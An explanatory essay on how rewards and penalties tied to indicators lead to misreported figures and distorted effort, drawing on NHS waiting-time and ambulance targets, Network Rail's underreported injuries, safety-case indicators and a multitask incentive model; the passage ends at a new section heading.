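# Misreported numbers and distorted behavior: two harms of pressure on safety indicators

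## What are the two harms, and why does one number hide both?

Attaching rewards or penalties to a number can lead to two harms, misreporting and distorted behavior. In misreporting, the reported figure differs from what an honest count under the same rules would give. In distorted behavior, the figure is accurate, but people have shifted effort toward what it counts and away from what it leaves out.

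Under a rule that emergency patients must leave the department within four hours, one hospital might miss the limit and change the recorded times. Another might meet it by moving nurses from the surgical wards, where patients then wait longer for pain relief. Both publish the same good figure, so a minister who reads it cannot tell them apart, or tell either from a hospital that improved its emergency care. Someone checking the records would catch the first hospital but find nothing wrong at the second, because its recorded times are true.

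### Indicators, targets and safety cases

An indicator is a number that people use to judge how well a person, an organization or a system is doing. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* gives a stricter technical definition, a set of statistics that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The trouble starts with this substitution. For example, officials count minutes because they can't directly measure how good emergency care is.

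A target is a value that somebody requires an indicator to reach. Many are threshold targets, which an organization either meets or misses. If the target is 95% of patients within four hours, 94.9% earns no credit. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe government by targets as a control loop in which somebody specifies measurable results in advance, somebody monitors performance against them, and consequences follow from the measurement. England's public health service, the NHS, ran a harsh version of this in the early 2000s. From 2001 the health ministry combined about 50 kinds of targets into a single star rating for each health organization and published the ratings. Managers of badly rated organizations faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Indicator pressure consists of the rewards, penalties and publicity that depend on an indicator's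 value.

Safety engineers work with a similar arrangement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades, and developers of AI systems have begun to. The author starts from a broad claim, such as that a driverless taxi is safe enough to carry passengers in one city, and breaks it into narrower claims that engineers can support with tests or data. Some of those claims depend on assumptions about the future. Suppose the author assumes that a remote operator will answer within ten seconds when a taxi gets stuck and calls for help. That may be true at launch but no longer hold six months later, if the fleet has tripled and the number of remote operators hasn't kept up. So the company tracks the share of calls that operators answer in time. This share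 is a safety performance indicator, a number that people track in operation to see whether an assumption in a safety case still holds.

If the share drops below the level the argument depends on, the company may have to take taxis off the road, so there is predictable pressure to keep the share up. Somebody could leave the missed calls out of the log. Or the operators could answer every call within ten seconds and put it on hold, which would make the log perfect but leave the taxi stuck across a junction.

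### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem covers both harms, though people tend to quote it as if it covered one. In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who worked on how to evaluate social programs, wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is known as Campbell's law, but Campbell called them laws, and the plural is the better description because he described two effects, one on the number and one on the work.

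Campbell's police example shows both harms. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that some officers corrupted the indicator by not recording complaints, or by waiting to record them until they had solved the crime. He also found that some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, because each confession helped the clearance rate. This corrupted criminal justice, and if many of the confessions were false, as Skolnick believed, it corrupted the indicator too. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

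Goodhart's law is narrower, though people often treat it as the same idea. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, the economist Charles Goodhart made the remark at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, while discussing the new fashion for monetary targets, and later described it as a throwaway. He said that any regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The regularity he was discussing linked the money supply to things governments cared about, especially inflation. Bevan and Hood explain that people change their conduct once they know the data will be used to control them. The relationship that made the money supply figures useful can therefore break down even if every figure is correct.

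False data could also break a regularity, but Goodhart's wording does not separate that case from distorted work. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that later writers have stretched the law to cover any case in which people push on a metric until further pushing stops helping or does damage. Campbell's sentence is more useful for separating false figures from distorted work.

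### The goal, the true value and the reported value

Let G be the goal of the people who set the indicator, such as good emergency care. Let q be the true value of what the indicator counts, such as the real share of patients who left within four hours, and let r be the reported value. Misreporting widens the gap between r and q, while distorted behavior makes q a less reliable measure of G.

Since r and q come in the same units, the gap between them is a matter of subtraction. Write r₀ and q₀ for the values before the pressure begins, and r₁ and q₁ for the values afterwards. Then:

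r₁ − r₀ = (q₁ − q₀) + [(r₁ − q₁) − (r₀ − q₀)]

The reported improvement equals the true improvement plus the growth in the reporting gap. Suppose an emergency department gets 80% of its patients out in time but reports 81% because its records are sloppy. A year after a target is introduced, the true share is 86% and the reported share is 95%. The hospital announces a gain of 14 points. Six of those points are true improvement, and the other eight come from the gap growing from one point to nine. A reader who sees only the 14-point gain can't tell this, because many other splits would add up to the same total.

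G does not appear in the equation. It usually has no units, so nobody can subtract it from anything. For an outsider, a rise in q is evidence about G, which may be strong or weak. Before the target, a hospital with short emergency waits was probably well run, with enough staff and free beds. After the target, it may still be well run, or its managers may have shortened waits by letting something else get worse. The waits are equally short and real in both cases, but they are now weaker evidence that the hospital is well run.

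Indicators are often meant to move effort toward what they count. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998) worry a great deal about side effects in *The NHS Performance Framework*, but they also observe that publishing performance data has little purpose unless it changes behavior. A minister who sets a four-hour target may be content for nurses to leave the surgical wards. The shift is a harm only if the overall goal is met less well than the figure suggests, and people disagree about goals. Van Thiel and Leeuw (2002) point out in *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* that public policies often have several goals, which sometimes contradict each other. Somebody therefore has to say what the indicator was for before anyone can establish distorted behavior, whereas an auditor can establish misreporting without settling that question.

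### Gaps that exist without pressure

Records are wrong for many reasons. Goddard and colleagues interviewed staff at eight NHS hospital trusts (the bodies that run hospitals) and the officials who oversaw them. Several respondents had no confidence in the figures because they thought the underlying data contained so many errors. A return on patient complaints required a second classification system on top of the one already in use, and one medical director suggested that "we save ourselves 5 hours and make the figures up". Those figures would have been false, but the director wanted to save time rather than hit a particular value.

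The link between q and G can also weaken when everyone behaves well. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a Dutch case in which the percentage of crimes that the police solved was falling, although the authorities were arresting, prosecuting and punishing more offenders. Crime had become more violent, but the indicator gave a serious crime no more weight than a petty one. The police were also catching more offenders in groups for a single shared offense, such as vandalism, so the average number of crimes per offender fell. The researchers who studied the case concluded that the indicator, not the police, was performing badly. An indicator can even stop distinguishing good performers from bad ones because every organization has become good at what it measures.

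So a gap proves little about pressure. The harm from pressure is how much further r is from q, or how much less we can learn about G from q, than if there were no rewards and penalties. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them. We can instead compare figures from before and after a target was set, but that comparison can mislead because crime, medicine and record-keeping also change for other reasons.

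### Earlier names for the two harms

Other writers had already drawn roughly this distinction, but in terms that now conflict. In 1995 the economist Peter Smith published a list of eight unintended consequences of publishing performance data. Goddard and colleagues, including Smith, used part of that list to sort their interviews. Smith defined misrepresentation as the deliberate manipulation of data, from creative accounting to fraud, so that reported behavior differs from actual behavior. This produces a gap between r and q, but the term is narrower than misreporting because it requires intent. He defined tunnel vision as concentrating on the areas that the indicators cover and excluding other important ones, and gaming as altering behavior to gain a strategic advantage.

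Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, illustrate gaming with managers who deliberately underperform one year to avoid a demanding target the next. The managers report their results accurately, but they have produced less than they could have.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, divide the unintended consequences into two types, effort substitution and gaming. Effort substitution means reducing effort on unmeasured dimensions of performance, which is close to Smith's tunnel vision. Gaming means making measured performance appear better when it is not. They found no evidence of either in their study of England's four-hour emergency target.

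The word "gaming" therefore refers to a kind of distorted behavior in Smith's scheme, but to something closer to misreporting in Kelman and Friedman's. A manager who deliberately underperforms this year is gaming in Smith's sense but not in Kelman and Friedman's, because actual performance falls along with measured performance. A clerk who enters a false discharge time is gaming in Kelman and Friedman's sense, while Smith uses a different word for that. Kelman and Friedman's term is still broader than misreporting, since it also covers tricks that make performance look better without falsifying any record.

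Other authors do not consistently separate gaming from misreporting. Bevan and Hood define gaming as "reactive subversion", meaning following the letter of a target against its purpose, or letting performance slide where no target applies. Yet their evidence of gaming includes altered records. The World Bank's *Sifting through data to detect deliberate misreporting in pay-for-performance schemes* defines gaming as respondents misreporting information for their own benefit. Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026), in *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, list misrepresentation and gaming separately for the Italian health service, as Smith did. But the gaming they found consists of managers deliberately altering staff assessments to avoid conflict, which closely resembles reporting a false figure.

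Writers have also used related terms inconsistently. Goddard and Smith define measure fixation as pursuing success as measured rather than as intended, and distinguish it from tunnel vision. NHS Providers, the membership body for English health trusts, has warned about hospital league tables under the heading "tunnel vision", but then called the danger measurement fixation.

The distinction matters because people count cases of gaming. A claim that a third of ambulance services gamed their response-time target could mean that they altered the times or that they moved their depots from the countryside into town. Bevan and Hood report evidence of altered times in a third of English ambulance services, and strong allegations that some had moved depots. Only the altered times would make the published percentage false. "Misreporting" and "distorted behavior" are clumsier terms than "gaming", but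 they distinguish the two practices.

### Four situations behind one good figure

Bevan and Hood set out what may lie behind a report that an organization has met its targets. They count four possibilities. Put in terms of G, q and r, they look like this:

| What has happened | Reported value against true value | The goal |
|---|---|---|
| All is well | r matches q | Performance is as the controller wishes, including where nobody measures it |
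| The organization does well where it is measured and unacceptably badly elsewhere | r matches q | G suffers outside the area that the indicator covers |
| The organization hits the target and misses the point | r matches q | Actions run against the purpose of the target itself |
| The organization missed the target and manipulated the data | r is better than q | The controller does not learn even that the target was missed |

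Doing badly elsewhere and missing the point differ in where the damage falls. Bevan and Hood's example of missing the point comes from the 2005 British election campaign, when a voter's question apparently left Prime Minister Tony Blair at a loss. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours, and the voter said that in many cases patients therefore could not book anything further ahead. The target was meant to make it easier to see a doctor, but it made it harder for anyone trying to arrange an appointment for the following week, which was a failure even if no other service suffered.

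The reported figure is correct in three of the four rows. Proof that nobody altered the data would rule out only the last row, and the controller still could not tell a good hospital from two kinds of bad one. The rows can also overlap, since a hospital can neglect its unmeasured work and then adjust the figures anyway. Bevan and Hood include both outright fabrication and the exploitation of ambiguous definitions in the last row, and some of those cases are hard to place even when one asks whether an honest recount of the same events under the same rules would give the same number.

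The controller's problem, on their account, comes from not knowing which type of provider is reporting. They describe four types. "Saints" disclose their own failures. "Honest triers" do not volunteer failures but do not manipulate the data either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the controller's goals but exploit the system when they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. If a minister knew that saints ran every hospital, a good figure would be fairly good news. Otherwise, the figure is compatible with all four rows. The mix can also shift under pressure, as honest providers see that those who game the system do better than they do.

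In England's emergency departments, outside evidence helps show how much of a reported improvement was real. Officially, the share of patients who spent more than four hours there fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring quarter of 2004. Bevan and Hood compared official figures with patient surveys. In 2002/03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, while 69% of the patients surveyed said they had been seen within that time. Two years later the official level was 96% and the survey figure 77%. The comparison is rough, because patients may misremember and the two official figures are not quite the same statistic. Still, the survey figure rose by about as much as the official one, which makes it unlikely that the whole improvement came from misreporting.

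The gap of around 20 points remains unexplained. Both surveys were done after the star ratings began, so they cannot show whether the pressure caused the gap or the gap already existed. As for the goal, the National Audit Office, which audits central government spending, found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. That evidence is good, but it covers only emergency departments. Much of the performance data came from the same organizations that the ratings judged, and nobody audited it systematically. Bevan and Hood thought the reported improvements were dramatic, but concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine or how much of it was offset by losses outside the targets.

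## How do figures become false, and how often has it been found?

An official total depends on somebody noticing each event and several people passing on the report. Suppose a British track worker hurts his back lifting a rail in 2009 and can't do his full job for a week. The law at the time required employers to report any work injury that kept someone from the full range of normal duties for more than three days in a row. Safety staff call this a lost-time injury. For the injury to appear in the official figures, the worker has to tell his supervisor, the supervisor has to log it, somebody has to classify it correctly, and somebody else has to include it in the total.

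At Network Rail, the company that runs most of Britain's railway track, this chain failed at every stage. The fullest account is the *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011) from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body. RIDDOR is the set of regulations on reporting injuries. The review team held 81 interviews, opened a confidential reporting line and examined five years of injury data.

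### One injury on its way to the total

Workers may not report an accident at all. RSSB heard of people who struggled on at work while colleagues helped them, or who said nothing because they already had a few days off. They were afraid that managers would cut their overtime or give them the worst shifts, and repeated reorganizations made them fear for their jobs. They also believed that time off after an accident counted the same as sick leave under the attendance policy, whose last stage was dismissal. Section managers said they would normally make an exception for accidents, but most track workers didn't know that.

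Temporary laborers had even more to lose, because many worked on zero-hours contracts. These guarantee no work, so contractors could stop calling anyone they found troublesome. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* likewise found that more injuries went unreported among people in insecure jobs.

Even if the worker reports an injury, the supervisor may not log it. Some Network Rail staff heard that an accident would not go into the system if they reported it more than 24 hours late, although a sprain can take days to become serious. Some contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting. An earlier study compared eight contractors' own databases with the industry-wide one and found only 33% of 3,316 incidents in both. Most of the missing incidents were within the shared database's scope.

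Next, somebody has to give the injury the right code. Network Rail's accident form recorded how many days the person had lost, but the legal test was whether he could do his normal duties. If our worker came in the next morning to answer phones, the form would show no lost days and the database would class the injury as not reportable. A clerk who followed the company's procedure would therefore have produced a false figure. Other people exploited this gap deliberately, paying injured staff to come back on light duties so that no long absence would appear. Where the record is a time rather than a code, staff can make it false by stopping the clock early, as happened in some New Zealand emergency departments.

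An injury with the right code can still be left out of the total. Network Rail used one database to report injuries to the regulator and others to compile its internal safety report, and nobody routinely checked them against each other. When the company re-examined five years of records, it found 75 major injuries missing from the internal report, or 14% of the corrected total. It attributed much of the error to confusion over the less obvious entries on the legal list of major injuries. The list includes fractures and amputations, but also "arc eye", an eye injury common among welders.

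Finally, people can invent numbers. Network Rail judged contractors on their accident rate, the number of reportable injuries per 100,000 hours worked. A project with three injuries in a million hours has a rate of 0.3. Adding half a million hours from another project lowers the rate to 0.2 without hiding any injuries, and RSSB found that people had moved hours between projects in this way. Numbers are even easier to invent when nobody else has taken the reading, as with the false pollution readings that auditors filed for factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

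### Falsification, carelessness and fear

All these cases count as misreporting because an honest recount would give a different number. But the motives differ, and so does the extent to which the target caused the misreporting.

RSSB sorted the railway failures into slips, mistakes and deliberate breaches of the rules. The reviewers found no evidence that slips contributed and some evidence that mistakes did, and they concluded that deliberate breaches were by far the largest part. That last category is broad enough to include both a contractor with an unwritten policy against reporting and a laborer who hides a sprain to keep his job. The contractor is falsifying a figure. The laborer probably doesn't care about the figure, but he is afraid of a manager who does, so the pressure on it reaches him indirectly.

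Careless errors should look different from deliberate undercounting, because someone who is confused about a rule may overcount as well as undercount. In a study summarized by LexisNexis (2014), researchers questioned 97 American establishments that kept official injury logs. Half used the official definition of a recordable case. The other half also included cases outside it, such as every compensation claim or every injury that anyone mentioned, however slight, which made their records look worse than the rules required. *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization* cites research in Washington State in which 90% of employers failed to record injuries correctly in the federal survey. It seems unlikely that all of them were cheating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* lists employees'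 fear among the causes of the American undercount, along with complex definitions and employers who don't know what they have to report.

Network Rail's re-examination of its lost-time injuries removed 23 from the internal total for 2005/06, then added 14, 5, 37 and 43 to the totals for the next four years. The shift to undercounting is consistent with growing pressure, but a misunderstanding that could only lower the count would produce the same pattern. More injured staff were returning on light duties, and some managers wrongly thought this made an injury non-reportable. Arup's *2010/11 Q3 Data Assurance Report* (2011), an independent check of Network Rail's data, also attributed inaccuracy in a related injury measure to misread classification rules. The direction of the errors is therefore fairly weak evidence of motive.

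### Ambulance times and waiting lists in England

Bevan and Hood collected evidence of falsified figures from the years of the NHS star ratings, and the clearest case involves ambulances. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening calls within eight minutes. In 1999/2000 some managed only 40%. After the target became a key part of the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70% by the end of 2002/03.

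The number of calls at each response time should fall unevenly as the times get longer, and nothing about traffic should make eight minutes stand out. But when the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, examined the records, it found a tall spike at eight minutes in some services. This strongly suggested that somebody had reclassified calls answered in eight to nine minutes as under eight. The inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

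A spike is weaker evidence of false records in an emergency department. Waits there also bunched at the four-hour limit, though much less sharply, but a nurse can look at the clock and move a patient after three hours and fifty-five minutes, so accurate records would bunch too. An ambulance crew has much less control over the last thirty seconds of a drive, so the ambulance spike is harder to explain innocently. We still can't tell from it how many response times were changed, and the figure of a third applies to services, not calls. Even the unaltered times were hard to compare, because some services classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, and it was unclear when the clock should start.

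The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had "inappropriately" adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had been doing so for about three years or more. The cases ranged in severity from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to what appeared to be deliberate manipulation of the figures. Four trusts identified the problem themselves, while the other five cases came to light only after outside pressure.

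The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending in England, followed this up with spot checks at 41 trusts between June and November 2002. Its auditors found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them, and evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Three is best read as the minimum number of these trusts that misreported deliberately, because auditors who find a wrong entry still have to infer why it is wrong, and anyone who falsifies a waiting list with a little care can make it look like a clerical error.

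The gap between official and patient-reported emergency waits, 96% against 77% in 2004/05, is weaker evidence of falsification. The National Audit Office had found weaknesses in how departments recorded time. Most of their information systems were older than the target, and some were over ten years old. Poor systems, patients' faulty memories and falsified times could each explain part of the 19-point gap, and the survey doesn't show how much each contributed.

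Bevan and Hood conclude that a significant minority of organizations gamed the system, from 7% (the three trusts out of 41) to 33% (the ambulance services) in the studies they cite. They do not estimate a rate for the whole health service, because the evidence of gaming was "largely serendipitous and haphazard". Investigators who follow up complaints will find a higher rate than exists elsewhere, but they will also miss falsification that nobody has noticed. Bevan and Hood add that a suspicious observer might think the lack of systematic audit was deliberate, since good figures suited the government too.

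### Counting the railway's missing injuries

The rail regulator noticed a problem with the injury figures by comparing two kinds of injury. Lost-time injuries, such as a sprain that keeps someone off normal duties for four days, are normally more common than major injuries, such as a broken leg, and much easier to hide. At the start of 2005/06 Network Rail and its contractors reported about three lost-time injuries for every major one, but by the end of 2009/10 the ratio was about one to one. Either the work had become much less likely to cause lost-time injuries without a similar fall in major ones, or many lost-time injuries were going unreported.

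RSSB used the same comparison to estimate how many. If M is the number of major injuries, L the number of reported lost-time injuries and k the normal ratio between the two, then:

missing injuries = kM − L

The reviewers took k to be between 2.7 and 3. From this they estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries were missing from the figures over five years in the two divisions that maintain and build the railway, or 37% to 42% of the number that should have been recorded. Their estimate for the whole company was 27% to 34%.

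The estimate depends on the ratio k, which ranged from 2.6 to 4.5 in the three years before Network Rail took maintenance in-house in 2004 and returned to 2.7 in 2010 after the company explained the rules to everyone again. Employers in mining, quarrying and utilities reported about 3.4. Construction employers reported only about 2, which would make the estimate considerably smaller, although the national safety regulator believes that construction firms underreport too. Network Rail's own search of its records found a net total of 76 missing lost-time injuries, so most of the missing injuries are inferred from the ratio. The company explained that the records held too little information and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved. That is plausible, and an injury that nobody mentioned would leave no record to find.

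The evidence that pressure was the cause comes partly from timing. Network Rail began to monitor contractors' accident rates in 2004/05, and in 2006 it suspended the contractor Carillion from bidding for new work over safety concerns that included its accident rate. Its own maintenance teams came under pressure later, with certificates for accident-free days from 2006 and safety league tables from 2007. The ratio fell at different times too:

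| Year | Lost-time injuries per major injury, maintenance (mostly Network Rail staff) | Lost-time injuries per major injury, infrastructure projects (mostly contractors) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 2006/07 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 2007/08 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 2008/09 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 2009/10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2010/11, after the new briefing | 2.9 | 2.5 |

The maintenance column fits the explanation well, but the contractors' column fits it less well because their ratio was already low in the first year and there is no separate figure for them from before the pressure began.

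In comparable parts of 2009/10 and 2010/11, staff logged almost the same number of minor injuries, 835 and then 801, but the share that the company classed as reportable rose from 3.8% to 10.2%. So most of the 2010 recovery came from correctly coding injuries that staff were already logging, rather than from frightened workers starting to report them. This doesn't settle whether the earlier codes were mistakes or lies, because managers now had clearer instructions but also knew that the regulator was watching and that somebody was checking the accident reports.

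People described some of the motives to RSSB. Managers of maintenance units said that those at the top of the league table were praised and the bottom ten were reprimanded. Section managers dreaded having to go to London to see the maintenance director after a reportable accident in their team. Staff had noticed that the first thing some senior managers asked after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?" Contractors feared losing work. Bonuses seem to have mattered less, because at Network Rail they depended only indirectly on the accident rate, and the reviewers did not think they had been a significant cause. The reviewers also found no evidence that directors or senior managers had told anyone to hide injuries. The directors had believed that better equipment and working practices explained the falling accident rate.

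All this testimony comes from people who agreed to talk, and the reviewers say these people were not a statistical sample. The reviewers followed up with 36 people who had contacted the confidential line, and 31 of them thought there was a problem, but people who ring such a line usually have something to report. Some line managers had also deliberately not passed on the notice advertising the line, which may have reduced the number of reports. The railway was already under suspicion, since the review began with a ratio that looked wrong. The 37% to 42% is a reasonable estimate for two divisions of one company, but a poor guide to how much an ordinary employer leaves out.

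### Employers' records against other records

Researchers can look for missing injuries by comparing two sets of records, without waiting for a scandal. Washington State University's *Accident under reporting and safety climate*, which describes the work of the psychologist Tahira Probst's laboratory, distinguishes workers who don't tell their employer about an injury from employers who don't tell the regulator. If a worker has filed a medical claim for a work injury and the employer's log has no matching entry, the failure is probably the employer's. Claims records leave out injuries for which nobody filed a claim, so this comparison is much better at finding injuries that employers failed to report than injuries that workers kept from their employers.

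In 2008, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti examined whether employers' underreporting varied with a firm's safety climate, roughly the shared sense among staff of how seriously the firm takes safety. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) found that, across 1,238 employees in 33 organizations, the way supervisors enforced safety predicted how many accidents went unreported. This correlation can't establish that supervisors caused the underreporting, but it is consistent with what the railway workers said.

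Other comparisons have also found large gaps. *Psychosocial safety climate, emotional exhaustion, and work injuries in healthcare workplaces* compared the injuries that 214 hospital staff reported in a survey with the hospital's register and found only 36% agreement. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, about a Korean semiconductor company, cites earlier studies in which employees left up to 81% of work injuries and illnesses unreported, though that figure is the top of a range and may not be typical. The same paper cites the US Government Accountability Office, which concluded that workers, employers and clinicians all feel pressure not to report, and that common reasons for workers' silence are fear of discipline and schemes that reward low injury rates.

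*Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments Made Using Data* describes the most useful comparison for judging the scale of missed injuries. Researchers matched individual cases in six American states between the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers and the records of workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for work injuries. They estimated that the survey had missed almost 340,000 lost-time injuries and the compensation systems over 180,000, including around 69,000 missing from both. Unlike the railway figures, these cover ordinary employers, but they include every kind of omission and don't separate those caused by pressure from those caused by ignorance of the rules.

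The 69,000 has to be an estimate, because matching two lists can't turn up an injury that is on neither. The textbook method works from the overlap. Say the compensation records hold A injuries, the survey holds B, and m injuries are in both. The survey then caught a share m/A of the injuries in the compensation records. If it caught the same share of all N injuries, then B = N × m/A, and so:

N = A × B / m

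If one list has 600 injuries, the other has 500, and 400 are on both, the method estimates 750 injuries in all. The two lists together hold 700, which leaves 50 on neither list. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an injury's chance of being on the other. That assumption fails when workers are afraid to report, because a worker too frightened to tell the employer is unlikely to file a claim either. The overlap then makes both lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate is too low.

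## How can an accurate number mislead?

Even if clerks logged every injury and nobody altered a response time, the figures could still mislead, because people decide what to work on partly by what is counted. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2004), the official record of the British parliament, the MP Tony Wright passed on an example from the head of the civil service. The government had a target to increase the number of farmland birds, and the easiest way to meet it was to breed birds in cages and release them. A count that included those birds would be accurate, but the government wanted more birds as a sign that farmers were looking after the countryside, and releasing caged birds would increase the number whether or not farmers were doing so.

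The bird scheme would require someone to think of a trick, but people can shift effort from uncounted work to counted work without any trick, even when they care about both.

### Two tasks and one bonus

Economists usually explain this drift with a model by Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. They developed it in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. The model starts from the fact that most jobs involve several tasks, and an employer can measure only some of them. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces but of worse quality. If inspectors catch the bad pieces, the workers may take less care of the machines instead.

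In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort has a personal cost, and the employer can offer a bonus for whatever it can measure. Here is a small version with two tasks, where e₁ is effort on the measured task and e₂ is effort on the unmeasured one. The worker is conscientious and values each task at 1 per unit of effort, even without a bonus. The cost of the effort is:

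cost = ½e₁² + ½e₂² + 0.5e₁e₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task is more tiring than the one before. The last term means that work on either task makes the other more tiring, as happens when both draw on the same day's energy.

The worker adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. If the employer pays a bonus of b per unit on the measured task, this happens when:

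e₁ + 0.5e₂ = 1 + b

e₂ + 0.5e₁ = 1

For a bonus b between 0 and 1, solving the two equations gives e₁ = ⅔ + 4b/3 and e₂ = ⅔ − 2b/3. The last two columns below show the work's value to an employer who values both tasks equally and to one who values the unmeasured task three times as much as the measured one.

| Bonus | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value if the tasks matter equally | Value if the unmeasured task matters three times as much |
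|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A bonus of 0.5 doubles the indicator, which remains perfectly accurate, but halves the unmeasured work. An employer who values the two tasks equally gets 25% more value overall, far less than the indicator's 100% rise, and one who cares mostly about the unmeasured task loses by offering the bonus.

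The worker values the unmeasured task just as much as before, but puts less effort into it because the extra work on the measured task has made it more tiring. So an employer who hires only conscientious people will still have this problem, though a smaller one than an employer whose staff don't care about the unmeasured task at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus. Let v₁ and v₂ be what a unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the employer. Suppose the measurement is exact, so that the worker's pay involves no luck. Then, in this example, the bonus that leaves employer and worker best off between them is:

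b = v₁ − 0.5v₂

If the unmeasured task were worth nothing, the employer should pay the full value of the measured work. If both tasks are worth 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured task is worth 2, the best bonus is zero, even though the employer can measure the other task perfectly. The employer therefore can't solve the problem by measuring that task more accurately.

The 0.5 in the formula comes from the last term of the cost, and the answer depends heavily on that term. At one extreme, the worker has a fixed stock of attention and doesn't mind how it is divided, so any bonus on one task draws all the attention to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodeling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. A builder offered such a bonus would neglect the details that nobody can write into a contract.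 Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if the job is worthless without attention to those details, a fixed price is best.

At the other extreme, work on one task makes the other easier. If the last term becomes −0.5e₁e₂, a bonus of 0.5 raises measured effort from 2 to 2.67 and unmeasured effort from 2 to 2.33. Whether a target damages unmeasured work therefore depends on how the two kinds of work are connected, which nobody can tell from the indicator.

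Some evidence suggests that employers behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which either employed their own salespeople or used independent agents on commission. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for profits or sales, while franchisees, who also own the long-term value of their restaurant, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. This evidence is indirect because it shows what employers chose, not what workers would have done under another contract.

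The model also suits a salesperson on commission better than a hospital with a threshold target. A hospital at 94% has a strong reason to pull staff from other work to reach a 95% target, but it gains nothing by pulling more once it gets there. Weisbrod (2025), in *Financial Rewards for Health Care Program Outcomes*, nevertheless draws the similar lesson that when some health care goals are much harder to measure than others, weak rewards have an advantage over strong ones because they push people less hard toward the measurable goals.

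### Follow-up appointments at Bristol Eye Hospital

In the early 2000s, Bristol Eye Hospital had a waiting-time target for first outpatient appointments but not for follow-ups. Its clinical director, Richard Harrad, told Wright's parliamentary committee that the hospital had met the target by cancelling and delaying follow-ups. According to BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003), the hospital cancelled more than 1,000 appointments a month, and some patients waited 20 months longer than planned. As a result, 25 patients, most of them with glaucoma or diabetes, lost some or all of their sight over two years. One of them, an elderly deaf woman, went completely blind while the hospital repeatedly postponed her glaucoma appointment.

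The hospital did see its new patients on time, so a recount would have confirmed its figures. But a follow-up patient already has a diagnosis, often of a disease that destroys sight if it isn't monitored, while a new patient may have nothing serious. The target therefore shifted appointments toward people who, on average, probably needed them less.

The number 25 comes from forms on which staff recorded clinical incidents, and Bevan and Hood say it is likely to be an underestimate. Wright complained in the debate that the figure grew from tens to hundreds as the story spread, and had reached thousands by the time *The Sun* printed it.

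It is harder to say how many of the 25 would have kept their sight without the target. Harrad told the BBC that targets were "not in themselves a bad thing" and complained that they had come with no extra resources. A hospital with too few appointments has to make some patients wait even without a target, and some of the delays would have fallen on follow-up patients anyway. But Harrad ran the clinical side of the hospital, and he said plainly that it had met the target at the expense of follow-ups. This is unusually direct evidence that a hospital shifted effort away from other patients to meet a target, because most hospitals don't volunteer that information.

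Other evidence suggests that Bristol was not an isolated case. A report from the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, found that Welsh waiting-time targets appeared to have focused mainly on first appointments, regardless of patients' clinical need. ABDO, an association of opticians, publicized a parliamentary group's finding that up to 22 people a month were permanently losing sight because of delayed or cancelled hospital appointments. That figure covers every cause of delay, including staff shortages, so it is a poor measure of the targets' effects. But the imbalance in what officials count has lasted. More than twenty years after the Bristol case, RCOphth (2025), the professional body for eye doctors, was still complaining that there were no waiting-list targets for follow-ups and that NHS England did not regularly publish the data.

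### Ambulance depots and risky operations

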